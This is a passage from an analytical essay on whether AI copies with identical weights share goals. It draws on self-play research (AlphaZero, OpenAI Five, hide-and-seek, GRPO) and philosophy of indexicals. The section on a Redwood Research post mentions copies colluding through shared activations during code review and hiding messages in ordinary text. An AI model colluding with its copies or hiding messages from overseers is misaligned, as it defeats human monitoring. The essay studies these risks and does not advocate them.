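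The version that beat OG had a rating of 254, so these tests cover only the early part of training. The researchers expected a team spirit of 1 to be best later on, but they did not test it. A second full training run, called Rerun, raised team spirit only from 0.3 to 0.8 and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. At 0.8, a hero's own raw reward still counts for more than twice as much as a teammate's (0.36 against 0.16). Rerun differed from the original in many other ways, so its results don't show that 0.8 is better than 1, only that copies can form an extremely strong team without having identical rewards.

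The tests also measured skill, not cooperation. A team can improve because its members help each other more or because each fights better, and the ratings don't show which. We therefore know that team spirit affected how fast the copies learned to win, but not how much it changed the way they treated each other.

For a short period, OpenAI chose the team spirit at random from four values before each game and gave the network the chosen value as an input. The same weights could then have learned to play selfishly in one game and selflessly in the next, depending on that value. The researchers hoped this would encourage a wider range of playing styles, but they dropped it after deciding that it wasn't helping. They do not report whether the copies behaved differently at different values.

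### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI found a similar mixture of teamwork and conflict in a much smaller system. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents trained to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, so the hiders have time to prepare.

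After that, every hider gets +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Teammates share these rewards completely from the start, unlike in OpenAI Five. The rewards don't always add up to zero, because the teams can differ in size, but apart from a penalty for leaving the playing area, anything that rewards one team penalizes the other.

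In all the experiments the paper reports in detail, the hiders and seekers use the same weights. Each agent acts on its own observations, which include its role. Over hundreds of millions of games, each side repeatedly learned to counter the other's tactics.

| Stage | What the agents learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
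| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The second stage appeared after about 25 million games, and the fifth after about 380 million. At every stage after the first, the network learned a tactic that worked against other copies of itself.

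It also learned to help teammates. Hiders often fetch separate boxes for the same shelter, and when defending against the fifth tactic, teams of two and three lock 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. Those figures are only modest evidence of teamwork, since three hiders can lock more boxes than one even without cooperating, and there are at most nine boxes to lock.

In a variant of the game, the seekers try to collect food, and the hiders lose whatever reward the seekers gain. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, three hiders worked together to trap the two seekers, although all five were copies of the same network. During the preparation period, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner, while the third followed at a distance and then quickly fetched a box to help wall them in. The hiders also learned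 to use two long boxes so that the seekers couldn't get out.

Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own weights. These agents went through the same six stages but needed more games. The paper doesn't quantify or explain the difference, but one likely reason is that shared weights are trained on every agent's experience rather than just one agent's.

This is the only comparison here that bears directly on the weak claim, and it offers little support for it. Agents with different weights also learned the tactics that require teamwork. Sharing weights sped up learning, but that included learning to defeat copies on the other team, so the speedup is not a sign that identical weights made the agents more inclined to cooperate.

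## How reward assignment decides what shared weights learn

When one set of weights plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its two returns always add up to zero, so no change to the weights can raise the total. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five still learned, because their training changes the weights in the direction that would help one player if the opponent's weights stayed fixed.

### Two slopes

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat a game as a function of the two players' weights. They write $\phi(v, w)$ for how well a player with weights $v$ does against a player with weights $w$. It is positive if $v$ tends to win and negative if $v$ tends to lose. In what they call a symmetric zero-sum functional-form game, swapping the players reverses the result:

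$$\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$$

If the rules favour one seat, as they do in the counter game, we can let $\phi$ be the average return when a coin toss decides who starts. Setting $v = w$ gives $\phi(w, w) = -\phi(w, w)$, so $\phi(w, w) = 0$ for every $w$. A player therefore breaks even on average against a copy of itself, however well it plays.

The counter game makes this concrete. Suppose two players play perfectly except on the opening move, where the winning choice is to take two of the five counters. One player takes two with probability $x$, and the other does so with probability $y$. When the first of them starts, it wins with probability $x$, so its average return is $2x - 1$. When the other starts, the first player's average return is $1 - 2y$. The coin toss gives each case half the weight, so

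$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2y) = x - y$$

Suppose both players take two with probability 0.5. If we change the weights of both copies together so that both probabilities rise to 0.6, $\phi$ is 0.6 − 0.6, which is still zero, so the slope is 0. If we change only the first player's weights so that its probability rises to 0.6, $\phi$ also rises by 0.1, from 0 to 0.1, so the slope is 1.

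The same thing happens in any game of this type. Write $\nabla_1 \phi$ for the slope of $\phi$ as the first player's weights change and the second's stay fixed, and $\nabla_2 \phi$ for the reverse. With many weights, each of these is a list of numbers, one per weight, and is called a gradient. When both players change together, the two gradients add up:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\phi(w, w) = \nabla_1 \phi(w, w) + \nabla_2 \phi(w, w) = 0$$

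The sum is zero because $\phi(w, w)$ is zero for every $w$, so its gradient is zero too. Any small change that would help a player therefore hurts that player equally when the opponent makes it. But $\nabla_1 \phi$ alone need not be zero. It is zero only where no small change to the weights would, to a first approximation, help against the current opponent.

Self-play follows $\nabla_1 \phi$, the gradient of the payoff $\phi$ with respect to the learner's weights only. In Balduzzi and colleagues' version, each round freezes a copy of the current weights as the opponent and looks for a change that does better against it. The changed weights then play both sides in the next round. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for a language model that plays text games against itself. It treats each seat in turn as the learner, with the other seat's actions as part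 of the environment, and adds the two seats' gradients together. It defines a separate objective for each seat because the return averaged over both seats is always zero.

After one such step in the counter game, both copies take two with probability 0.6, and they again break even against each other. The improvement shows up only against a player with different weights, such as the old version, which either copy would now beat by 0.1 per game on average.

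### Three ways to assign the same returns

Training programs usually cannot calculate $\phi$ directly, so they learn from the returns of sample games. They need a rule for reward assignment, which determines whose return reinforces whose actions. This section compares three such rules.

- Own-role reward reinforces each action with the return of the role that took it.
- Pooled reward reinforces every action with the sum of both roles' returns.
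- One-side reward reinforces every action with the return of one fixed role, whichever role took the action.

Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, and let $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ be the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ when it observes $o_t$ at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. Adding these directions over all the actions that role 1 took in a game gives

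$$S_1 = \sum_{t \in T_1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $T_1$ is the set of steps at which role 1 acts. $S_2$ is the same sum for role 2. A step along $S_1$ makes everything role 1 did more probable, and a step against it makes all of that less probable. With $G_1$ and $G_2$ as the two roles' returns and $\mathbb{E}$ as the average over games, the three rules change the weights along

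$$g_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}\left[G_1 S_1 + G_2 S_2\right]$$

$$g_{\text{pooled}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(G_1 + G_2)(S_1 + S_2)\right]$$

$$g_{\text{one-side}} = \mathbb{E}\left[G_1 (S_1 + S_2)\right]$$

We can see what each of these climbs by asking how the weights affect the probability of a whole game, $P$. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in the game and of any chance events, such as dice rolls. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the chance events drop out of the gradient because the weights do not affect them. This leaves $\nabla_\theta \log P = S_1 + S_2$. For any quantity $G$ that depends on how the game went,

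$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{\text{games}} G\, \nabla_\theta P = \sum_{\text{games}} P\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log P = \mathbb{E}\left[G (S_1 + S_2)\right]$$

Because both copies change when the shared weights are updated, training with one-side reward follows the true gradient of role 1's average return under that joint change, and training with pooled reward follows the true gradient of the sum of both roles' average returns.

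Own-role reward leaves out part of this slope. It multiplies $G_1$ by $S_1$ alone, which gives the slope of role 1's return when only role 1's policy changes, and then does the same for role 2. Murphy gives the general formula for several learners, in which each has its own weights and follows the gradient of its own return. If the learners share weights, their gradients add up. In a zero-sum game the sum is $2\nabla_1 \phi(w, w)$, so own-role reward gives the same slope as self-play.

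In practice, programs also subtract a baseline from each return, usually an estimate of the return a player could expect from that seat. Li and colleagues note that this reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the player's actions. Most games favour the first mover, so the baseline has to account for the seat. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes how some language-model systems keep a separate baseline for each role. Subtracting a baseline does not change which player's return reinforces which player's actions.

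### A game about trying

In a zero-sum game, the players' pooled reward is always zero, so every action's update is multiplied by zero and the weights never change. If only one side's reward is used, the effect depends on whether the policy can see which role it has.

Suppose two copies each decide whether to try. If only one tries, it gets +1 and the other gets −1. If both try or neither does, both get 0. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the copies in roles 1 and 2 try. Role 1's average return is then

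$$p_1(1 - p_2) - p_2(1 - p_1) = p_1 - p_2$$

and role 2's is $p_2 - p_1$. Trying costs nothing, so each copy gets a higher return by trying, whatever the other does.

If the policy's input does not indicate its role, both copies receive the same input and try with the same probability, $p$. Under own-role reward, each role's return rises with its own probability of trying, so both roles push $p$ upward. Under one-side reward, role 1's return rises when role 1 tries more and falls equally fast when role 2 tries more. Because both roles share $p$, these effects cancel on average.

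If the policy also receives its role as an input, the same weights can produce a different probability of trying in each role, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Own-role reward raises both probabilities. One-side reward raises $p_1$ and lowers $p_2$, until the copy in role 1 always tries and the copy in role 2 has learned to lose on purpose by never trying.

| | Role hidden: slope for $p$ | Role visible: slope for $p_1$ | Role visible: slope for $p_2$ |
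|---|---|---|---|
| Own-role reward | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Pooled reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-side reward (role 1's return) | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Someone might object that a policy that sees its role is really two policies stored in one file, so the copies no longer share anything important. A network with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows that this need not be so. Let the role input $r$ be +1 for role 1 and −1 for role 2, and let the probability of trying be

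$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + br)}}$$

The two copies have identical weights at every moment, and each copy uses both $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 0$, each copy tries half the time. Under own-role reward, the slope is 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so one step of size 1 raises $a$ to 0.5, and both copies then try with probability 0.62. Under one-side reward, the slope is 0 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, so the step raises $b$ to 0.5 instead, and the copies then try with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38.

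The table provides the comparison that was missing for OpenAI Five. The game, inputs, starting weights and sharing of weights are the same in every row, and only the reward assignment differs. Copies compete under one rule and one copy gives way under another, so sharing weights does not determine which happens. This is a calculation about a toy game, and a large network might generalize from its training in ways that a network with two weights cannot, but the strong claim covers small networks too.

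AlphaZero's sign changes implement own-role reward. If a programmer removed them, so that the program recorded every result from White's point of view and searched for high values on both players' turns, the program would be using one-side reward. The input includes the colour of the player to move, so the network could learn to play well as White and to help White win when playing Black. Pooled reward would set the target at every position to zero, which would give the search no basis for choosing one move over another.

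Pooled reward is useless in zero-sum games only because the total cannot change. In games where both players can gain, such as the prisoner's dilemma, pooling gives the copies a total they can raise together.

### A cancellation theorem

A training setup can pool reward by accident. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that one way of training a language model on zero-sum games removes the whole learning signal.

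Each game is a table of numbers. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the number where they meet is the row player's gain and the column player's loss. The model proposes a strategy for each player in a single response. It is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in work on language models. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less probable.

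In the version that the theorem covers, training scores each response twice. Response $k$ gets $r_k$ as the row player and $-r_k$ as the column player, and all these rewards go into one group. Nie and colleagues call this role-merged GRPO. Suppose there are two responses, with row rewards of 3 and 1. The group then contains 3, 1, −3 and −1. Its average is exactly zero and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The first response therefore gets an advantage of +1.34 in one role and −1.34 in the other. Both apply to the same text, so for any response $y_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

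$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k) + \frac{-r_k}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k) = 0$$

If every reward is zero, the standard deviation is also zero, but there is no signal to cancel. The cancellation is exact in every batch, so collecting more data would not help. Under one-side reward in the trying game, the cancellation holds only on average.

The theorem applies only when the same output serves in both roles and both rewards enter the same normalization group, so it does not show that zero-sum self-play with GRPO teaches nothing in general. Nie and colleagues say it does not cover self-play with separate copies of the policy, or with groups that treat the roles differently. It also leaves out the KL term, a penalty that many training programs add to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. That term can still change the weights, but it carries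 no information about how to play.

Using each output twice adds $r_k$ to $-r_k$ for the same action, so the rewards cancel, which is equivalent to pooling them. In an ordinary match, White's moves and Black's moves are different outputs. Putting their rewards into one group would still give an average of zero, but each move would keep the sign of its own player's result. The update would then use own-role reward divided by a constant.

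In *GameSmith*, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by recording each seat's observations and actions separately and giving each seat its own return. They first trained a small model to imitate a larger model's games, and self-play then raised the small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9. Those benchmarks do not measure how well the model plays, but the weights evidently learned something from games whose returns always add up to zero.

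Nie and colleagues instead removed the competition. They rewarded a response according to how close its pair of strategies was to an equilibrium, so the model had a single target that did not depend on a role.

### When self-play settles down

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy that forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself will at least break even, on average, against any opponent.

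If self-play stops changing the weights, it naturally stops at an equilibrium, where $\nabla_1 \phi$ is zero because neither copy can improve against the other. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for games in which policies compete to give answers that people prefer. All the players share one policy, and each update follows the gradient with respect to one player's policy while the others' are held fixed. Any policy at which the updates stop is an equilibrium. The proof applies to policies whose individual probabilities training can adjust freely. A neural network can also get stuck where no small change to its weights helps but a very different policy would help. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a superhuman program can be far from equilibrium.

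*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) explains why a single policy is enough to find an equilibrium in a symmetric game. The textbook method trains two learners against each other. If both start with the same policy, the symmetry of the game gives them the same problem to solve, so they make the same update and their policies stay identical in every later round. The second learner is therefore redundant, and one learner can play itself instead. The paper proves that the average of this learner's policies over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. The players have identical policies here because they are opponents in symmetric positions, and the proof does not require them to share a goal.

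Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a self-play learner's average shortfall against perfect opponents shrinks towards zero in zero-sum games with many steps. The total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of steps played, ignoring slower-growing factors. The learner chooses the strategies for both sides and keeps a high and a low estimate of each action's value. The player who wants a large return uses the high estimate and the player who wants a small one uses the low estimate, so each side is optimistic about its own prospects and explores. The algorithm runs faster on games in which players take turns, such as Go, which have equilibria that need no random choices. But it stores separate estimates for every possible state, and a full game of Go has far too many states for that.

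### When it goes round in circles

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time. A learner that mostly plays rock can improve against its own copy by playing more paper. Once both copies mostly play paper, the learner can improve by playing more scissors, and after that by playing more rock again.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a neat geometric version of this, called the disc game. Each player is a point on a disc, so it has just two weights, and

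$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

The disc is like a clock face with a radius of 1. A player beats any opponent less than half a turn behind it, going clockwise. On the edge, a player at 4 o'clock beats one at 12, 8 beats 4, and 12 beats 8, each by 0.87. These three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A player at the centre ties with everyone, so two copies there are in equilibrium.

Self-play follows the slope $\nabla_1 \phi(w, w) = (w_2, -w_1)$. At 12 o'clock, where $w = (0, 1)$, the slope is $(1, 0)$, which points right. Everywhere except the centre, it points clockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre. With very small steps, the weights therefore circle the centre at a constant distance. Each new version beats the one just before it, but after a full lap the player has the weights it started with. With larger steps, the weights also drift outward, away from the equilibrium.

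Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this happens in other games too. They study a family of standard learning rules in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some chance of being chosen. In the idealized case of continuous learning, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely many times. The average of the policies over time still approaches an equilibrium, just as the average position of a point circling a clock face is the centre. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' result, which is about the average policy, not the latest one.

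Engineers can often stop the cycling by adding a constant pull towards more random play. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) proves that suitable terms of this kind give a symmetric zero-sum game a single symmetric equilibrium. In the disc game, the payoff only pushes a player sideways, so even a weak pull towards the centre turns the circle into an inward spiral. The learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study also favour random play, but they weigh that preference against a running total of past payoffs, which can grow until it outweighs the preference.

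*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) notes that plain policy-gradient self-play tends to cycle, diverge or become chaotic in games with hidden information. The paper compares seven algorithms on five such games, including a kind of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over about 7,000 training runs, it measures exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win from the trained policy. When carefully tuned and pushed more strongly towards randomness than usual, ordinary policy-gradient methods did at least as well as methods designed specifically to find equilibria. This suggests that good engineering can often control cycling, though four of the five games were similar and the paper does not claim to settle the matter.

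### What the shared weights climb

Some games do have a single quantity that self-play raises. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each player has a rating $f$ that depends only on its own weights, and the result is the difference in ratings:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

The simplified counter game is transitive, and a player's rating $f$ is its probability of opening correctly. Training with own-role reward then increases $f$, which we might call skill. Within a game, each copy still plays for its own side's result. The copies could look like they share an objective because they become more skilful together, but skill is a property of the weights that changes between games.

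Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum functional-form game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, a player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Most games have both parts. Where the cyclic part matters, they write, "there is no longer a clear objective", because a change that helps against one opponent can hurt against another.

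Pooled reward and one-side reward each train both copies' actions to increase a fixed function of the shared weights. That function is the total of the returns under pooled reward and one role's return under one-side reward. Own-role reward trains each copy to increase its own return against an opponent that changes whenever the copy does, so the function being increased changes with every update.

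The disc game shows that self-play may not be improving any fixed objective. Suppose that every small step of self-play raised some function of the weights, $F(w)$, that measured an objective common to both copies. Then $F$ would be higher after a full lap than at the start. But a full lap returns the weights to their starting values, so $F$ would also have to return to its starting value, which is a contradiction.

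## What it means for two copies to have the same goal

The disc game rules out one kind of common objective, a fixed quantity that self-play always increases. Copies could still have the same goal in other senses. They may compute the same function from inputs to actions, or receive the same reward in training. They may have goals that fit the same description, such as "my side wins". Or the same states of the world may satisfy both copies' goals. People who expect copies to work together usually mean the last of these, but the others are easy to mistake for it.

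| Pair | Same function | Same training reward | Same description | Same outcome wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's copies as White and Black | Yes | No | Yes ("my side wins") | No |
| OpenAI Five teammates at a team spirit of 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes ("my team wins") | Yes |
| A job candidate and her mother | No | – | No ("I get the job", "my daughter gets the job") | Yes |
| Duplicates who each want the only prize | Yes | – | Yes ("I get the prize") | No |
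| Duplicates who want a forest preserved | Yes | – | Yes ("the forest survives") | Yes |

The candidate and her mother want the same outcome, although they have different minds and would describe their hopes differently. The duplicates who want the prize have identical minds and would describe their hopes in the same words, but they still compete. A shared reward rule can be misleading in the same way, because a rule such as "+1 to the winner and −1 to the loser" gives the two players opposite rewards.

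### Goals that contain the word "I"

The same description of a goal can specify different outcomes if it contains words like "I", "my" and "now", because what these words refer to depends on who uses them and when. Philosophers call them indexicals. The philosopher John Perry gives a well-known example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

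Perry argues that no other term can replace "I" in this explanation. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. In a variation, he sees himself in a mirror, fails to recognize himself, and believes that the man in the mirror is making a mess. That belief is about Perry himself, but it makes him speed up to catch the man rather than stop.

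Perry's solution is to distinguish the state a believer is in from what the person believes. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and we can expect each of them to check their own cart. But each has a belief about a different person, so their beliefs differ. Some philosophers doubt that "I" raises a special problem, but Perry defends his original view in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). The argument about copies depends only on the less controversial point that two people can use "I" to refer to different people.

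AlphaZero's input contains something like an indexical, since it marks pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. If the input showed that White was ahead but not which side the network was playing, the network would have no basis for choosing between protecting White's lead and attacking it.

### Wanting to be the winner

Perry's example is about belief, and David Lewis applies a similar idea to desire in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Philosophers usually take the object of a desire to be a proposition, which Lewis understands as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Someone who wants a forest preserved wants the actual world to be one where it survives. Lewis argues that the object of a desire is better understood as a property the person wants to have.

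One of Lewis's examples is Rudolf Lingens, Perry's character, an amnesiac lost in a library. In some possible worlds, several people fit everything that Lingens knows about himself, and some of them find their way out while others don't. Lewis says Lingens wants to live in such a world "as one of its winners, but not as one of its losers", so a list of the worlds he likes would leave out which person he wants to be in them.

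Lewis calls a desire of this kind *de se*, or about oneself. He treats a *de dicto* desire, which is about what the world is like, as a special case of a *de se* desire. On his view, someone who wants the forest preserved wants to have the property of living in a world where it survives.

Whether two duplicates in the same world can come into conflict depends on which kind of property they both desire. If both want to live in a world where the forest survives, either both get what they want or neither does. But if both want to have won the prize, one can get what it wants while the other doesn't.

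A *de se* desire doesn't always lead to conflict. Lewis's examples include wanting to be healthy, and two duplicates can both be healthy. Conflict also requires that one person's success prevent the other's, as it does in a zero-sum game.

Lewis and Perry would describe competing duplicates differently. Lewis discusses another of Perry's characters, Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Suppose Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way that affects what he believes. According to Lewis, the two men believe the same thing, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. In Perry's terms, they are in the same state but have different beliefs.

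If we extend this to desire, two duplicates who each want the prize have the same goal in Lewis's terms and different goals in Perry's. In either case, we should expect them to compete.

### Egoists and conservationists

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) provides two terms, character and content, that help keep the two senses apart. A word's character is the rule that determines what it refers to in each context, and its content is what it contributes to a statement on a particular occasion. The character of "I" is, roughly, that it refers to whoever is speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001) explains that "I" has a single character but different contents in different contexts. Kaplan imagines two people who each think "I am getting bored" when only one of them is. They cannot have thought the same thing, because one thought is true and the other is false.

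We can treat a goal in the same way, as a function $\chi$ that takes a context $c$ and returns an outcome:

$$\chi_{\text{prize}}(c) = \text{the person in context } c \text{ gets the prize}$$

$$\chi_{\text{forest}}(c) = \text{the forest survives}$$

The second function returns the same outcome in every context. Kaplan calls a character like this fixed.

Suppose a machine makes an exact duplicate, B, of an egoist, A, the night before a contest with one prize. In the morning, both want "that I get the prize", but "I" refers to a different person in each case, so A wants A to get it and B wants B to get it. Since there is only one prize, A can win only if B loses. Duplicating the egoist created this conflict without anyone training the two to oppose each other.

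If the original person had wanted to preserve a forest, A and B would agree about the outcome. They might still disagree about how to achieve it if, for example, A read that fire is the main danger and B read that logging is. But each would have a reason to share what it had learned, whereas the egoists could gain by misleading each other.

Whether identical minds want the same outcome depends on whether their goal refers to the mind that holds it. Shulman's emulation A could not rely on her copy B because "my descendants" refers to different people when B uses the words.

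A goal can refer to the person who has it without being selfish. A conscientious worker might have the goal "finish the job I was given", but two copies with that goal would work against each other if their jobs conflicted. Kaplan's theory is about words, not neural networks, but by analogy a network's weights can supply the rule while a copy's role supplies the person or side the rule applies to. Copies with identical weights then aim for the same outcome only if the rule gives the same outcome in every role.

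### Senses of "the same AI"

"The same AI" is ambiguous too. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asks when two actions belong to the same AI and lists several possible tests:

- **Weights:** the same model produced both actions. A looser version counts models as the same if they come from one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, even if developers later trained them differently.
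- **Context:** the model had the same text in front of it for both actions.
- **Activations:** both actions depend on the same intermediate numbers, which the network computes as it processes its input.
- **Memory:** both actions came from processes with access to the same stored notes.
- **Reward:** training reinforced both actions with the same reward.
- **Role in training:** the actions came from situations in which training gave the model the same kind of incentive.

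Weights, rewards and activations can vary separately. In one of the post's examples, Claude and GPT take turns writing responses, and training gives them the same reward, as if they were a single player, even though their weights differ. In another, a model writes some code and then reviews it for security flaws, using the same weights for both tasks. If the review instructions come after the code, the model can reuse its activations from the first task, including any that carry a signal to cooperate in something harmful. If the developers instead put a new instruction at the very beginning of the review text, the model has to compute new activations.

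The game-playing systems also match on some tests and not on others.

| Test | AlphaZero as White and Black | OpenAI Five teammates | OpenAI Five opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Activations | Partly shared if the search tree carries over | Partly shared | Separate |
| Reward | Opposite | Same at a team spirit of 1 | Opposed |
| Role in training | Alike | Alike | Alike |

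Opponents in these games have the same weights and the same role. The post makes a similar point about debate, a training method in which two copies of a model argue before a judge. The debaters may count as the same AI because their positions are symmetric, although only one can win.

The post's most useful example for self-play is a game in which one language model plays three players, red, blue and green. The model's actions as each player are trained only on that player's reward. Red's actions at different moments can form a joint strategy because they share a reward, but nothing directly trains red to help green.

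Most language models are transformers, networks that process text piece by piece and use activations from earlier pieces when they process later ones. Green's move can therefore depend on activations the network computed while processing red's move. When training reinforces green's move, it also adjusts how the network produced those activations. The post cautions that unless the programmers block this, training shapes the computation in all but the last part of the network to help all three players.

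That is a real form of sharing, but it doesn't give the players a common goal. A better understanding of the rules would help all three, and each would use it to try to win. The sharing could also hurt a player. If red's text contains a plan, training on green's reward could change how the network processes that text, making the plan easier for green to counter.

The post also suggests why identical weights might matter. Models with the same training history might have similar harmful goals, which would make them more inclined to coordinate. They might also find it easier to settle on a signal without prior agreement, or to hide messages in ordinary text. These possibilities support the weak claim, but the post does not test them.

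The post's tests all concern how a system was set up. A commenter suggests another test, called revealed identity, based on whether an AI treats another AI as itself and cooperates with it accordingly. This can't be inferred from their having the same weights, so someone would have to observe the systems to find out.

### What "I" could refer to in an AI

If an AI model has goals about itself, whether its copies share those goals depends on what it counts as itself. For a person, the body usually settles that question. *This Is So Claude! (2026)*, a paper on how to draw the boundaries of an AI mind, discusses several rival answers. On one view, each running instance is a separate self, or more than one if the model's persona, or apparent character, changes. On another, every stretch in which the same model shows the same persona belongs to one self, even across separate conversations.

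The paper also describes research that distinguishes six ways an AI can understand itself: as its weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system together with its tools and surroundings. The researchers test whether models can adopt these views of themselves and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

Whether the two egoists are rivals depends on what each means by "I". They are rivals if each means only itself, but if each means everyone with the same mind, either can win the prize for both. Similarly, an AI would have a reason to help its copies if its self-regarding goals covered every copy of its weights. Identical weights alone would not give it that reason, because each copy could have self-regarding goals that covered only its own instance.

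When AlphaZero plays itself, each copy tries to checkmate the other, and this would still be true if we defined an AI as its weights and counted the two copies as one AI. That definition would make the strong claim trivially true, because an AI has the same goals as itself, but it wouldn't change any of the moves.

### The objection that AlphaZero has no goals

The discussion so far assumes that AlphaZero could have "my side wins" as a goal. A sceptic might object that AlphaZero only makes predictions and searches through moves, so its games show nothing about motives.

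The sceptic is right that predicting an outcome is different from preferring it. AlphaZero's value estimates affect play because programmers wrote a search that favours moves with high values. If they reversed that rule for one player, a copy with the same weights would search for ways to lose, although the network's move probabilities would still favour good moves. In AlphaZero, the weights alone don't determine what a copy plays for. This counts against the strong claim, which assumes that a model's weights encode whatever it pursues.

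OpenAI Five doesn't search ahead, so the sceptic can't attribute its aims to a search procedure. Whatever makes each copy fight for its own team was learned in training and is stored in its weights.

Whether this counts as having a goal depends on what goals are. Lewis takes beliefs and desires to be whatever states play the causal roles that common-sense psychology assigns to them. He thinks a systematic version of that psychology would look like decision theory, in which probabilities and values together govern action. AlphaZero meets part of this standard. It ranks outcomes, predicts which moves lead to them, and chooses differently when its predictions change. But a person's desires also interact with each other and with beliefs about many subjects, while AlphaZero never has to weigh winning against anything else, so at most it has something like a goal within the game.

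A sceptic can reasonably set a higher standard for having a goal and conclude that AlphaZero has none. In that case, its games against itself provide no direct evidence about the motives of systems that do have goals. The example of the duplicate egoists still shows that identical minds with goals in the fullest sense need not want the same outcome. But that example is hypothetical, and it leaves open whether any AI model resembles an egoist.

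### The objection that both copies serve one goal

Another objection is that AlphaZero does have a goal, but only one, "find the best move for whoever is to move". On this view, both copies pursue that goal, so they are no more in conflict than two runs of a calculator.

This is a good description of the function that the weights compute. But "best" means best for White on one turn and best for Black on the next, so the description covers two incompatible outcomes. Perry's distinction explains why the single description is still useful. If we know that several shoppers each think "I am making a mess", we can predict that each will check their own cart. Similarly, knowing the function that both copies of AlphaZero compute lets us predict that they will play for opposite sides and so conflict.

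The objection could also mean that both copies want the same outcome, a game in which every move is as good as possible for the player who makes it. Copies with this shared goal would sometimes play differently from AlphaZero. Suppose White can choose a complicated line worth +0.6 to White or a simple one worth +0.5. Both players will probably make several poor moves in the complicated line but will make none in the simple one. A copy that cared about the quality of everyone's moves could choose the simple line. AlphaZero's search favours the complicated one because it compares only the expected results for White.

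The games therefore show that training can make the same weights pursue incompatible outcomes in different roles. They are weaker evidence about the copies' motives, if the copies have any. The network might have learned a single self-referring goal, "my side wins", or it might have learned two goals that refer to no self, "White wins" and "Black wins", with its input determining which one is active. In either case the copies would want different outcomes, and they would make the same moves in training, so we cannot tell from the record of play which description is correct.

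## Games in which copies could gain by cooperating

When AlphaZero plays itself at chess, its two copies have nothing to bargain over, because any result that is better for White is worse for Black. Their games therefore cannot show that copies would turn down a deal that would benefit both. This seriously limits the evidence from competitive self-play, because opponents outside such games can often both gain from a deal.

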